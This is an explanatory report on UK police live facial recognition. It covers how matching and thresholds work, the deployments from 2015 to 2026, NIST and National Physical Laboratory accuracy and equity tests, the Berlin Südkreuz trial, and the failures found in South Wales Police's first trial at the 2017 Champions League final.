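# Police facial recognition pilots: what they show about staged deployment and monitoring after release

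## How police facial recognition works and where it has been tried

Live facial recognition software compares the faces in a live camera feed with a set of photographs and signals when a face resembles one of them. Police forces use it to look for people in public places. Typically a force parks a van with cameras in a busy street, loads photographs of the people it hopes to find, and posts officers nearby to stop anyone the software flags. The software checks everyone who walks past, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police.

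Police forces in the United Kingdom began trying facial recognition in the mid-2010s, at a music festival, a street carnival and a football final, before any of them used it routinely. The trials led to independent evaluations, published error counts, audits and court judgments, so outsiders can compare what the police knew about the system before using it in public with what they learned from doing so.

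### From watchlist to stop

The fullest plain description of how police facial recognition works comes from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had challenged the force's trial of the technology, and the court found for him in part. In describing how the system worked, the court adopted the lower court's six-stage account, whose accuracy nobody in the case had criticised.

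1. The force compiles a watchlist, the set of face images that a deployment searches for. The software measures the features of each face and stores them as numbers.
2. A camera films people as they pass through its field of view.
3. The software finds the human faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. It measures the features of each isolated face and turns them into a set of numbers, the biometric template.
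5. It compares that template with the images on the watchlist.
6. It gives each pair of faces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike they are, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold fixed in advance.

Each template is a set of numbers computed from a single image of a face. Two photographs of the same woman, one taken in a custody suite and one on the street, produce different templates, so the software cannot look for an exact match. It measures how similar two templates are, and somebody has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

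South Wales Police built a watchlist for each deployment, mainly from custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. The lists held between 400 and 800 people, including people wanted on warrants and missing persons, and the software could hold at most 2,000. London's lists had grown to around 10,000 by 2024, according to PA Training's *Facial recognition technology and the police* (2024). A longer list creates more chances for a false match because the software compares every face with everyone on the list. Scanning a thousand passers-by takes half a million comparisons with a list of 500 and ten million with a list of 10,000.

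An alert is the software's signal that a passer-by may be someone on the watchlist. In South Wales it went first to an operator, a police officer who compared the two images. If the operator saw a match, officers nearby might get a message and approach the person, usually to ask a few questions. Otherwise, nothing more happened. The officers could search or arrest the person only if they had the legal power to do so, which an alert alone did not give them. An officer still needs reasonable grounds for an arrest, as the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, explains in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Even a correct alert often doesn't lead to an arrest. On one day in Cardiff in December 2017, eight correct alerts led to two arrests.

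Official descriptions differ on who checks an alert. *Live facial recognition*, a short public explainer from the College of Policing, the professional body that issues national guidance, describes the alert going straight to an "engagement team" on the street and does not mention an operator at a screen. A leaflet that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has handed to the public also leaves the decision to an officer at the scene. Anyone judging a pilot needs to know which arrangement the force used, because two checks in a row will not stop the same number of mistakes as one.

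South Wales Police deleted every biometric template immediately, whether or not it had raised an alert. It deleted the images behind an alert within 24 hours of the deployment, and kept the ordinary video and match reports for 31 days. These rules protect the public, but they also limit what evaluators can find out. False alerts are recorded because a person looks at each one. When the software fails to recognise a wanted person, nobody knows to search the stored video for them, so a force's alert log includes false alerts but not misses. To count misses, evaluators have to run a seeded test, in which they put known people, usually police staff, on the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras.

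### Setting the threshold

Suppose four people pass a camera and get the following invented scores. A wanted woman in good light scores 0.74 against her own photograph. A wanted man with his hood up scores 0.58 against his. A stranger who resembles somebody on the list scores 0.61, and another stranger scores 0.35.

With the threshold at 0.60, the software raises an alert for the woman and for the lookalike, but misses the man in the hood. Lowering it to 0.55 catches him but still flags the lookalike, and on a street with thousands of people it also flags every other stranger who scores between 0.55 and 0.60. Raising it to 0.65 clears the lookalike but misses the man again. No setting gets all four people right, because the lookalike scored higher than the wanted man. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better software or photographs can reduce both by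 separating the scores of wanted people from those of strangers.

The Court of Appeal noted that the manufacturer generally suggests a value but most systems let the user change it. Some British forces use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That number is a point on the software's own scale, not a 60 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person.

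Evaluators track the trade-off with the true positive identification rate (the share of passes by people on the watchlist that raise a correct alert), the false positive identification rate (the share of passes by everyone else that raise an alert) and precision (the share of all alerts that are correct). All three change with the threshold, and false alerts also tend to increase as the watchlist gets longer. A trial result therefore applies to the settings used in the trial, and it does not show how the system will perform if the force lowers the threshold when it expands.

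Choosing the threshold is also a policy decision, because a low threshold harms innocent passers-by, while a high one hinders the police and perhaps harms the next victim of someone they failed to find.

### Live, retrospective and handheld

Police use face-matching software in three ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes and the software checks them against a watchlist on the spot. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators take a still image after the event, say from a shop's CCTV, and search stored police photographs for a match. In handheld use, which the police call operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a phone app to check who they are. (The "operator" in that name is the officer holding the phone, not the person who reviews live alerts.)

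Police routinely run retrospective searches, which compare a suspect's image with stored photographs. The Home Office counts more than 25,000 of these a month on the national police database. Officers use the handheld app to check a person they have already approached. Live facial recognition scans the faces in a crowd, and most of the public record comes from trials of this use.

### From single events to fixed cameras

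- **2015–2016.** PA Training dates the first British police trial to August 2016, at the Notting Hill Carnival in London. Science Focus' *Live facial recognition* puts an earlier test at the Download music festival in 2015.
- **2016–2019.** The Metropolitan Police runs a series of trials in London.
- **2017–2019.** South Wales Police becomes the first force to use the technology regularly. Between May 2017 and April 2019 it deploys the system about 50 times, at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.
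- **2020.** The Metropolitan Police announces that it will move from trials to operational use, with cameras at signposted locations and watchlists made up mostly of people wanted for violent offences, as National Technology News reported in *Metropolitan Police to use live facial recognition*. In August the Court of Appeal rules against South Wales Police on privacy, data protection and equality law.
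- **2023–2024.** Regular use returns. Forces sent out vans 63 times in 2023 and at least 256 times in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* (2025). They scanned between 4.6 and 4.7 million faces in 2024.
- **August 2025.** The Home Office rolls out ten more vans for forces to use.
- **October 2025.** The Metropolitan Police starts a six-month pilot of cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London.
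- **2026.** The Home Office announces 40 further vans in January. In May the Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, and in June it announces fixed cameras for the West End, London's main shopping and theatre district.

The counts of "faces scanned" can include the same person more than once, so someone who crosses a square four times in an afternoon may add four or more to the total.

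Sources differ on how many police forces have used the technology. A Home Office factsheet published in December 2025 named thirteen forces that had used it by that November, out of 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. *England* (2026), a survey by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists three more: Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley. That makes sixteen, though some may have used it only a handful of times. Cambridgeshire borrowed vans from neighbouring Bedfordshire and scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough, a figure reported in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026). According to POST, police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only retrospective searches.

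This growth came mainly from vans until the Croydon pilot, in which the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street furniture at the two ends of the high street and monitored the feeds remotely, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The force switched the cameras on only when officers were on the ground to respond. It has since kept the Croydon cameras in regular use and planned more for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

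Accounts differ on whether those new cameras are permanent. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the force called them static but said it could move them as crime shifts. News reports that Crow's Nest collected in *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) described the Oxford Street cameras, due in December, as permanent. Although the cameras may well move, they give the force a standing capacity to scan the street, which a van that arrives for an afternoon does not. A pilot of the van therefore cannot settle whether the public will accept that capacity.

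The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police, which covers the railways, were also running trials at stations and shopping centres in August 2026 (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Forces have begun adopting the handheld app ahead of a possible national rollout (Wilding and Dathan, 2026, *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*). On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police facial recognition, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules (Home Office, 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*).

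Outside the UK, German federal police tried live matching on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, and the French city of Nice tried it at its carnival in 2019. *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026) lists Western Australia Police among forces deploying, testing or evaluating mobile facial recognition.

### What a pilot is supposed to add

Staged deployment means putting a system into use in steps, each of which should be passed before the next begins. A step can limit where the system is used, as in Croydon, who uses it, or what it does. For its handheld app, the Metropolitan Police planned a six-month proof of concept with a small number of trained users before considering wider use. It also launched its new retrospective search with access to only part of its custody photographs. A series of ever larger deployments is staged only if one of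 them could have failed and that failure would have held up the next.

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence of how a system behaves in real use and acting on it. It begins during a pilot and should continue after the pilot's report is written, because watchlists, software, thresholds and locations will still change.

Both practices assume that a limited pilot finds things that testing beforehand does not, and there are reasons to expect it to find a good deal. Engineers testing software can choose the photographs, the lighting and the size of the watchlist. In the street, people bunch together, wear hoods and look at their phones, and POST lists crowding, poor images and partly covered faces among the things that reduce accuracy. Tests on a set of images also don't show how an operator performs after watching a screen for four hours, or what happens when two officers stop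 a teenager who has been misidentified.

Pilots also have weaknesses. Few wanted people walk past on a given day, so the most important numbers are small, and the force chooses the place and the hours. British forces did not always follow the order that "staged" suggests. South Wales Police was using facial recognition on the street by 2017, but the study that the Home Office now cites as evidence of the software's fairness was published in 2023 by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

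## Testing before deployment: benchmarks and controlled trials

Before a police force uses facial recognition on the public, it can test the software on stored photographs, on volunteers in a laboratory, on video recorded in a real street, or on volunteers in a working railway station. Each successive test is closer to real use but gives the tester less control over the conditions. A force that skips the early tests may not find basic faults until officers have stopped the wrong people.

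### Ranking algorithms on stored photographs

The best-known tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which runs all the algorithms it receives from developers on the same photographs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes the test closest to police use, the one-to-many search. NIST assembles a gallery of photographs to serve as the watchlist, then searches it using a second set of photographs, only some of which show people in the gallery. Each search represents a person walking past a camera. NIST then calculates the FPIR and the miss rate (100 per cent minus the TPIR).

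The leading algorithms now do very well in benchmark tests. The French-owned IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every mugshot test, the largest of which searches a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40 per cent since 2025. The company published rankings but no error rates, though earlier results give some idea of them. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that IDEMIA matched 99.88 per cent correctly in the 12-million mugshot test in February 2023. In July 2024, ID Tech reported a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for NEC, the Japanese firm whose NeoFace software the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The Home Office has picked an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national face-matching service,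 partly because of how bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment.

Police buyers can easily rely on the wrong accuracy figure in NIST's results. One figure ignores the threshold and measures how often the right person appears among the most similar faces. It suits a detective who has a still image and time to look through the candidates. NIST reports another figure, with a threshold applied, for uses where false alerts must be rare, such as boarding an aircraft. Live facial recognition needs this second figure because nearly everyone who walks past should trigger no alert. Each developer chooses its own scale of scores and often changes it between versions, so a force cannot reuse a threshold from one product in another or assume that it will still be suitable after an upgrade.

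NIST also measures demographic differentials, which are differences in error rates between groups. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* reports that its 2019 study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs, and found differentials in most of the algorithms. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million American mugshots, NIST (2019) found that some algorithms did not have the high false positive rates found in others, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. A police force can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its product carefully.

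The current demographic test uses a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST sorts people by sex and by region of birth: East Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. For one algorithm NIST uses as an illustration, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women.

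NIST cautions against using these ratios to forecast who will suffer false alerts on the street. East Asian women were the largest group in the gallery, with about 94,000 people against 11,000 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman had far more chances to match a lookalike. A gallery with a different makeup would produce different ratios. NIST offers the figures to compare algorithms on this one gallery and to show that an algorithm performs differently across groups.

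### Why portraits cannot settle the matter

In 2020 the Metropolitan Police told a NIST conference that a bench test could not settle demographic differentials in live use. NIST's own account of errors supports that view. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on the photography. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall and very short people at an awkward angle. These conditions depend on where the police park the van and set up the camera. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects used photographs from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and none from video surveillance, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). NIST's general identification benchmark includes harder material, such as the side views,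 webcam pictures and press photographs listed in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). But these are still single pictures, and live software has to find a moving face in a crowd.

False positives, by contrast, occur even with excellent photographs. They arise when an algorithm gives systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, which can happen if its developer trained it on too few faces from that group. A bench test can detect this difference, but it cannot predict how many people a deployment will wrongly flag, since that depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks by.

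Laboratory trials with live volunteers cover some of the gap. The US Department of Homeland Security has sponsored several at its test facility, and the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) summarises two. In a 2023 study of 158 systems, 99 per cent gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants. In a 2025 study, some systems found the faces of 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned people but only about 76 per cent of darker-skinned people in certain scenarios. The second result concerns detection, the step before comparison. As with other misses, a force's alert log does not record these failures. The systems used older, non-proprietary methods, so the result should not be attributed to the products that British forces use.

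### The National Physical Laboratory's street test

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their algorithm was strong. They went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to learn how it performed in operational conditions, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the laboratory's work.

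In July and August 2022 the National Physical Laboratory sent 405 volunteers into the crowd at five ordinary police deployments, three in Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Queen Street, Cardiff. The volunteers were aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. Staff photographed each volunteer in the style of a custody picture and gave them a badge with a barcode. The volunteers then walked past the cameras, normally ten times each, and had their badges scanned each time so that the laboratory knew when they had gone by.

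None of them was on the watchlist that the police were using that day, because false stops would have disrupted the operation. The laboratory saved the video instead and replayed it through the NEC software that autumn with watchlists of its own:

1. To count misses, it used the volunteers' photographs together with about 178,000 custody images of other people. Any pass by a volunteer that did not produce the right match counted as a miss.
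2. To count false alerts, it removed the volunteers' photographs and left only the custody images. Any alert on a volunteer was then an error.

It ignored the tens of thousands of other passers-by in the video, since nobody knew who they were.

The test uses a very long watchlist because false alerts are rare. If a system wrongly flags one person in 60,000, a test of 4,000 passes will probably produce no false alerts, and the tester learns little. A longer list produces more of them, and the laboratory scales the result back down, assuming that a list one-tenth as long produces one-tenth as many. This holds as long as the rate is small. At a threshold of 0.60, the NEC software raised 12 false alerts in about 4,000 passes, or 0.30 per cent. Dividing by 17.8 to scale to a watchlist of 10,000 gives 0.017 per cent, or about one pass in 6,000. For a list of 1,000, the rate is about one in 60,000.

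At the same threshold, the software recognised the volunteers on 89 per cent of their passes. An earlier version of NeoFace had a recognition rate of about 72 per cent in the police trials of 2016 to 2019, with one false alert per 1,000 passes on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000.

The 89 per cent figure is partly the result of adjustments made after the trial. On the last day, in Cardiff, 33-degree heat broke the cameras, and the team installed a replacement without the usual tuning. Recognition dropped, so the laboratory re-ran that footage with settings that accepted smaller and less frontal faces. It then relaxed the settings for the London footage as well, which raised the TPIR from 85 to 89 per cent and the false alerts from ten to twelve. Police teams also tune their cameras, but without a record of who actually walked past.

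The study also shows how much street conditions affect accuracy. Mansfield ran about 4,000 still photographs of the same volunteers, some casual selfies, through the same algorithm against nearly the same reference set, and it ranked the right person first every time. On street video, with a threshold applied, it missed volunteers on 11 per cent of their passes.

### The same footage, a different product

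The National Physical Laboratory kept the footage so that it could test other software on it. It then tested the program behind the Police National Database's retrospective searches (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) and a live system, in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Reusing the footage allows a fair comparison between products, but every result then depends on the same four hundred people and the same five summer days.

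| | NEC NeoFace V4 (2023 report) | Corsight Apollo 4 (2026 report) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 405 | 401 |
| Passes | about 4,000 | 3,988 |
| Custody images on the test watchlist | about 178,000 | about 180,000 |
| Threshold | 0.60 | 55 |
| TPIR | 89% | 89% |
| False alerts in the test | 12 | 7 |
| FPIR in the test | 0.30% | 0.17% |
| FPIR scaled to a long police watchlist | 0.017% (10,000 images) | 0.017% (18,000 images) |
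| FPIR scaled to a short police watchlist | 0.002% (1,000 images) | 0.002% (1,800 images) |

The scaled rates match, but Corsight's watchlist was nearly twice as long, so it raised fewer false alerts on lists of equal length. It is hard to tell from 12 alerts against seven whether it would do so again. By ordinary counting statistics, seven observed events are compatible with a true average of about three to 14. For a watchlist of 18,000, that means a rate between one in 14,000 and one in 2,800, compared with the published figure of one in 5,700.

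Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the seven alerts as independent when they came from only three people. The 60 Black women in the test made about ten passes each and had a published average FPIR of 0.83 per cent at this threshold, but only one of them had any false alerts. That works out at five alerts for her, with one each for an Asian man and a Black man. Without her, the same test would have produced a rate of about one in 20,000. Specialists use the term "lamb" for someone like her, whose face the software scores as similar to many others. The NEC study also had a lamb, a volunteer whose photographs scored above 0.6 against five different strangers. Mansfield could find no specific reason for it.

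### Testing for differences between groups

Both studies calculate a TPIR and FPIR for each volunteer, average them within each group, and test whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would readily explain. Both use a t-test to compare two groups, and the Corsight study uses an analysis of variance to compare three or more, with the conventional significance level of 5 per cent. Neither study corrects for the number of comparisons it makes, which increases the risk of finding a difference that is not there.

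Neither evaluation found a statistically significant gap in misses by sex or ethnicity at its main threshold. The NEC software recognised Black women least often, on 83 per cent of passes against 90 per cent for everyone else, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.051). Corsight recognised White men least often, at 86 per cent, and Black men most often, at 94 per cent. Because the two products did worst on different groups in the same footage, a force that changes supplier cannot rely on the old supplier's fairness result.

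The NEC study also supports what the Metropolitan Police had said in 2020. The software recognised volunteers under 21 on only 84 per cent of passes, but this may be due to crowding rather than age. Most of them were cadets who all came on 16 July, the most crowded of the five days. On that day the software recognised people shorter than 170 centimetres on 77 per cent of passes and taller people on 91 per cent, a difference Mansfield attributes to taller people hiding shorter ones from the camera. A test on portraits could not have revealed this, and a trial on a quiet street might have missed it too. Across the five days the TPIR varied from 83 to 94 per cent, about as widely as it did between demographic groups.

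The findings on false alerts depend on the threshold. With the NEC software at 0.60, seven people triggered false alerts, four of them Asian, three Black and none White, which is too few to establish a difference. At 0.56, 33 people did, 22 of them Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the passes, and this imbalance was significant. The imbalance was starker with Corsight's software. At a threshold of 40, with all 180,000 images loaded, it wrongly flagged Black women on 10.2 per cent of passes and White women on 0.24 per cent.

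The laboratory calls a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant or are too small to matter in practice. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, which leaves less data to show a difference, so a system can pass the significance test either because it is fair or because it made too few errors to reveal unfairness. The laboratory acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to reveal any variation. Its verdict is still sound in practical terms, because unequal error rates do little harm when a force hardly ever flags the wrong person. But the underlying tendency remains, and Mansfield expects false alerts to fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people if a force's settings allow more of them. He recommends a threshold of 0.6 or higher where operations permit.

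Watchlist length can also affect whether software is rated equitable. At a threshold of 50, Corsight's false positive identification rate for Black women is 0.27 per cent with a watchlist of 18,000 images, which fails the College of Policing's guideline of less than one in 1,000. With 1,800 images, the rate is 0.027 per cent, which meets the guideline. The laboratory therefore rates the software at this threshold as not equitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one.

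Police leaders claimed more for the 2023 study than it can support. The chief constable of South Wales, Jeremy Vaughan, said that it "confirms that the way South Wales Police uses the technology does not discriminate", according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition*. But Mansfield tested an algorithm, and the way a force uses it also includes the choice of street, the watchlist and the conduct of officers. Madeleine Stone of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch replied that one false match in 6,000 was nothing to boast about in cities where cameras scan tens of thousands of people a day. Her point about scale is fair. About 35,000 people passed the cameras in Oxford Street on 14 July 2022, and at one false match in 6,000 the software would have wrongly flagged about six of them. Whether six is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged,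 which the laboratory did not study.

### A working station without police action: Berlin Südkreuz

From August 2017 to July 2018, the German federal police tested three manufacturers' systems live at Südkreuz station. About 300 regular travellers volunteered for the first phase, supplied photographs and carried a transponder that recorded when they passed through. The police could therefore count misses, as the NPL did, but over months of ordinary journeys instead of a day of instructed walks. They did not stop anyone on the basis of an alert.

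In October 2018 the German interior ministry declared the test a success, citing a hit rate above 80 per cent and a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers and digital rights campaigners, objected that the hit rate depended on combining the three systems' results, and that the systems had done worse individually.

The objection matters because each of the two ways to pool systems reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If an alert from any one system counts, the police find more of the people they want but also get more false alarms. Three systems that each flag one stranger in 1,000, and mostly different strangers, will together flag nearly three in 1,000. If all three systems must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but many hits are lost too, because all three must recognise the wanted person. Combining the hit rate from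 the first rule with the false alarm rate from the second would describe a system that nobody could build. Readers of a pooled result need both figures under the same rule, as well as the figures for each system on its own.

Even at the ministry's own false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a station with 90,000 travellers a day, roughly the traffic at Südkreuz, would have 90 false alarms daily. Because no officer acted on the alarms in the test, it could not show how police would cope with that number or how the people wrongly flagged would react.

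### What the tests hold constant

A force can expect roughly the 89 per cent that the NPL measured only if its deployment resembles the test in these respects.

- Light. All five of the NPL's days were bright and sunny, and Mansfield could not analyse the effect of weather. The study gives no figure for a wet evening in November.
- Crowd density. The laboratory asked volunteers not to bunch together and not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the NEC software's TPIR fell from 91 to 85 per cent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera.
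- Image quality. The volunteers' watchlist photographs dated from the same day as the walks and showed them without glasses. Real custody photographs may be years old. About 2,000 of the other custody images would not load at the default settings, and the laboratory left them out; in earlier deployments, poor watchlist images had tended to cause more false alerts.
- Operators. Nobody reviewed the alerts in either NPL study, so the error rates describe the software before any human check.
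- Watchlist content. The laboratory used equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups, about 30,000 images apiece. For a list of 10,000 that mirrored the Metropolitan Police's arrests, at a threshold of 0.56, Mansfield estimated one false alert in 920 passes for Black women and fewer than one in 10,000 for White women.

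## What the first South Wales trial found

South Wales Police won Home Office money for live facial recognition in January 2017 and used it at the Champions League football final in Cardiff less than five months later. In that time, the force chose a supplier, fitted out four camera vans, bought 12 laptops and 14 further cameras, and trained 38 operators. It also ran two test deployments, one in Cardiff and one in Swansea.

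The supplier, NEC, had an excellent laboratory record. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) had just compared 36 prototype algorithms on video of people not posing for the camera. NEC (2017) announced that it had come first, with half the runner-up's error rate on footage from an indoor stadium. But on arena footage, NEC's leading prototype failed to rank the right person first in 14 per cent of searches, even though the gallery held only 480 people. The report also listed requirements for a working system, including a small, carefully maintained set of photographs, a threshold that produces no more alerts than staff can review, and calibration in the field. South Wales Police had none of these in place when the football fans arrived.

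### How the evaluators worked

The Home Office made an independent evaluation a condition of the grant, and Cardiff University carried it out. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) followed the force from May 2017 to March 2018. The university's catalogue record lists South Wales Police as the funder, but the evaluation describes the system's failures in detail.

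They combined five kinds of evidence on live use:

- Six researchers watched operators at work for about 20 hours during the week of the final, and one researcher watched for another 17 hours at later events.
- The software exported a spreadsheet of every alert and its similarity score.
- Operators kept handwritten logs of whether they thought each alert was correct.
- 31 of the 38 operators at the final filled in a questionnaire.
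- In March 2018, seven volunteers walked past the cameras in a small field test.

The evaluators calculated precision by matching the spreadsheet to the logs. A "confirmed" alert in their figures is therefore one that an operator judged correct, which is weaker evidence than an officer's identity check. At three Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018, operators marked 22 of 48 alerts, or 46 per cent, as correct. Officers are known to have stopped 12 of those 22 people, seven of whom had been misidentified. So at most 15 of the 48 alerts, or 31 per cent, could have been correct.

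### The Champions League final

The force expected 170,000 visitors, and more than 310,000 people were in Cardiff on the day of the final. It ran cameras in the vans and at fixed sites, including the airport and the central station. The watchlist had about 1,200 images, and the force used the threshold of 0.55 that NEC had recommended. Over four days the software raised 2,632 alerts. Operators confirmed 78 of them, or 3 per cent, and the police made one arrest.

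Operators rejected 1,916 of the other 2,554 alerts, and the logs show no clear decision on the remaining 638. These counts come from subtracting the figures for two later events from the evaluators' totals. If the 638 were correct as often as the alerts with a clear decision, precision was about 4 per cent. Even if all 638 were correct, it was only 27 per cent.

The force's own count was different, with 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong and 7 per cent were right, according to BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. Peskett (2025), in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales been good value*, gives 2,632 alerts, 173 positive and 2,554 incorrect, but the last two figures add up to 2,727. The 173 matches the force's count and the 2,554 is the Cardiff total minus its 78 confirmed alerts, so somebody has probably merged the two counts.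 In every version the great majority of alerts were false, but the counts differ too much to give the precision to the nearest percentage point.

The chief constable, Matt Jukes, told the BBC that officers "did not take action" on the wrong matches. But the police data Peskett obtained record five times at the final when officers approached someone after an incorrect alert.

### A threshold set too low, then moved

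More than 1,600 of the alerts at the final scored 0.57 or less, so a threshold just above that would have removed about 60 per cent of all the alerts. Instead, operators spent long shifts dismissing faces that looked little like the photographs beside them, and researchers saw the operators become bored and frustrated.

The force raised the threshold to 0.60 for its next event, an Elvis festival in Porthcawl in September 2017. The software produced 18 alerts in two days, and operators confirmed 11 of them. The force thought 18 was too few and lowered the threshold to 0.57 for a boxing match in Cardiff in October. It kept that value for the autumn rugby internationals, then raised it to 0.59 for the Six Nations. The evaluators never learned why it chose 0.59. At one Six Nations match, they found alerts scoring as low as 0.55 in the exported data, apparently because one van's laptop still had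 the old settings.

These changes were based on how busy the operators were. Eighteen alerts at a small festival could mean that few wanted people came, or that many came and the software missed them. The alert count could not show which, and the force had no working measure of misses. Fussey, Davies and Innes argue in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2020) that officers' willingness to intervene changes as the number of alerts rises and falls, so changing the threshold can affect the human check as well as the software's output.

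### Poor photographs and lambs

Fifteen people on the watchlist for the final accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. Thirteen of their photographs were taken in uncontrolled conditions, and many of the fifteen showed the person squinting, smiling, frowning or turning away. The force had collected pictures from British, Spanish, Italian and other European agencies, and some came from social media or surveillance. It later blamed poor images from UEFA, European football's governing body, and Interpol. The evaluators found that the force had not understood how much image quality mattered.

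After the final the force used only good custody photographs, and it began a programme to improve how its staff took them. Nobody had budgeted for the programme at the start. Better photographs helped but did not remove the problem. At the boxing match, one woman's old photograph matched nine different people. Even with a newer algorithm and better images, another woman's photograph caused ten of the 70 alerts that operators marked as false across the autumn and Six Nations rugby matches. Davies and colleagues could see nothing wrong with that picture and suspected that she was a "lamb", a person whose face the system easily confuses with others.

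These women were lambs (people whose faces are prone to false matches) on the watchlist, whereas the National Physical Laboratory's lambs were volunteers in the crowd. The remedies differ. When a lamb is on the watchlist, officers are sent after a series of different strangers, and the force can end that by deleting one photograph. Police may repeatedly stop an innocent person who is a lamb in the crowd, and the force may not know that it has met them before. One man whom officers had wrongly stopped came back to the van to ask whether it was likely to keep happening.

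### Crowds, darkness and broken equipment

On the first day of the final, the force set the software to analyse up to ten faces in each of 30 frames a second, which was more than the laptops could process. One researcher saw an alert reach the operator 90 seconds after the software had found the match, by which time a person walking normally would be more than 100 metres away. An operator called the tool "operationally useless". On another occasion a dialogue box froze, and the operators had to wait while new alerts queued behind it.

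The force halved the number of faces per frame on the second day and later reduced the frame rate twice. By late November 2017 the limit was 50 faces a second, a sixth of the original. The Court of Appeal recorded that limit as the system's capacity in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*. NEC eventually recommended 20.

Even at 50, the software stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes when the street was fullest, as the crowd left the Scotland rugby match in February 2018. It appeared to be running normally, but one of the laptop's processors was fully loaded and the software could not spread the work across all four. Grother and colleagues had tested algorithms on recorded clips, letting each take as long as it needed, and warned that such a test does not reproduce a continuous live stream. NEC's first place in that test therefore did not show whether its software could handle two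 camera feeds on a laptop.

The system also worked poorly in low light. When daylight fades, the cameras raise their sensitivity, which makes the picture grainy and faces harder to detect. The newer algorithm coped better than the old one at dusk, but both failed after dark. By the end of the evaluation, the force was discussing more expensive cameras. Bright sun also caused trouble at the final because it washed out faces and made people squint.

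The 14 extra cameras had cost £4,800 each. At the New Zealand rugby match in November, one of them steamed up and could not be used. By February all 14 had the same manufacturing fault. The supplier replaced them under a three-year warranty in time for the Six Nations, but a force with an expired warranty would have had to pay more than £67,000 to replace them.

NEC had also agreed to supply a phone app that would send alerts straight to officers on the street. It had to run on the secure police Wi-Fi network, whose security settings seemed to interfere with it. The app lost its connection without notifying the user, and some alerts arrived late. An officer whose phone had disconnected saw the same blank screen as when nobody on the watchlist had walked past. The force never adopted the app.

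### Operators, street teams and records

An NEC engineer trained the operators in sessions of about three hours, which the evaluators considered quite basic. The force then held a briefing on the policing side. It gave no more formal training after the final, and new operators learned from people who had already used the system. Some operators who were used to CCTV zoomed out to follow people through the crowd, although the software needed close-ups of faces.

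The event went badly, but the operators' questionnaire responses were positive. They had confirmed 3 per cent of the alerts, yet all the respondents felt confident about using the system again, and 81 per cent rated the experience at least four out of five. Such ratings can show whether operators find a system easy to use, but not how many people it missed, because operators cannot see those misses.

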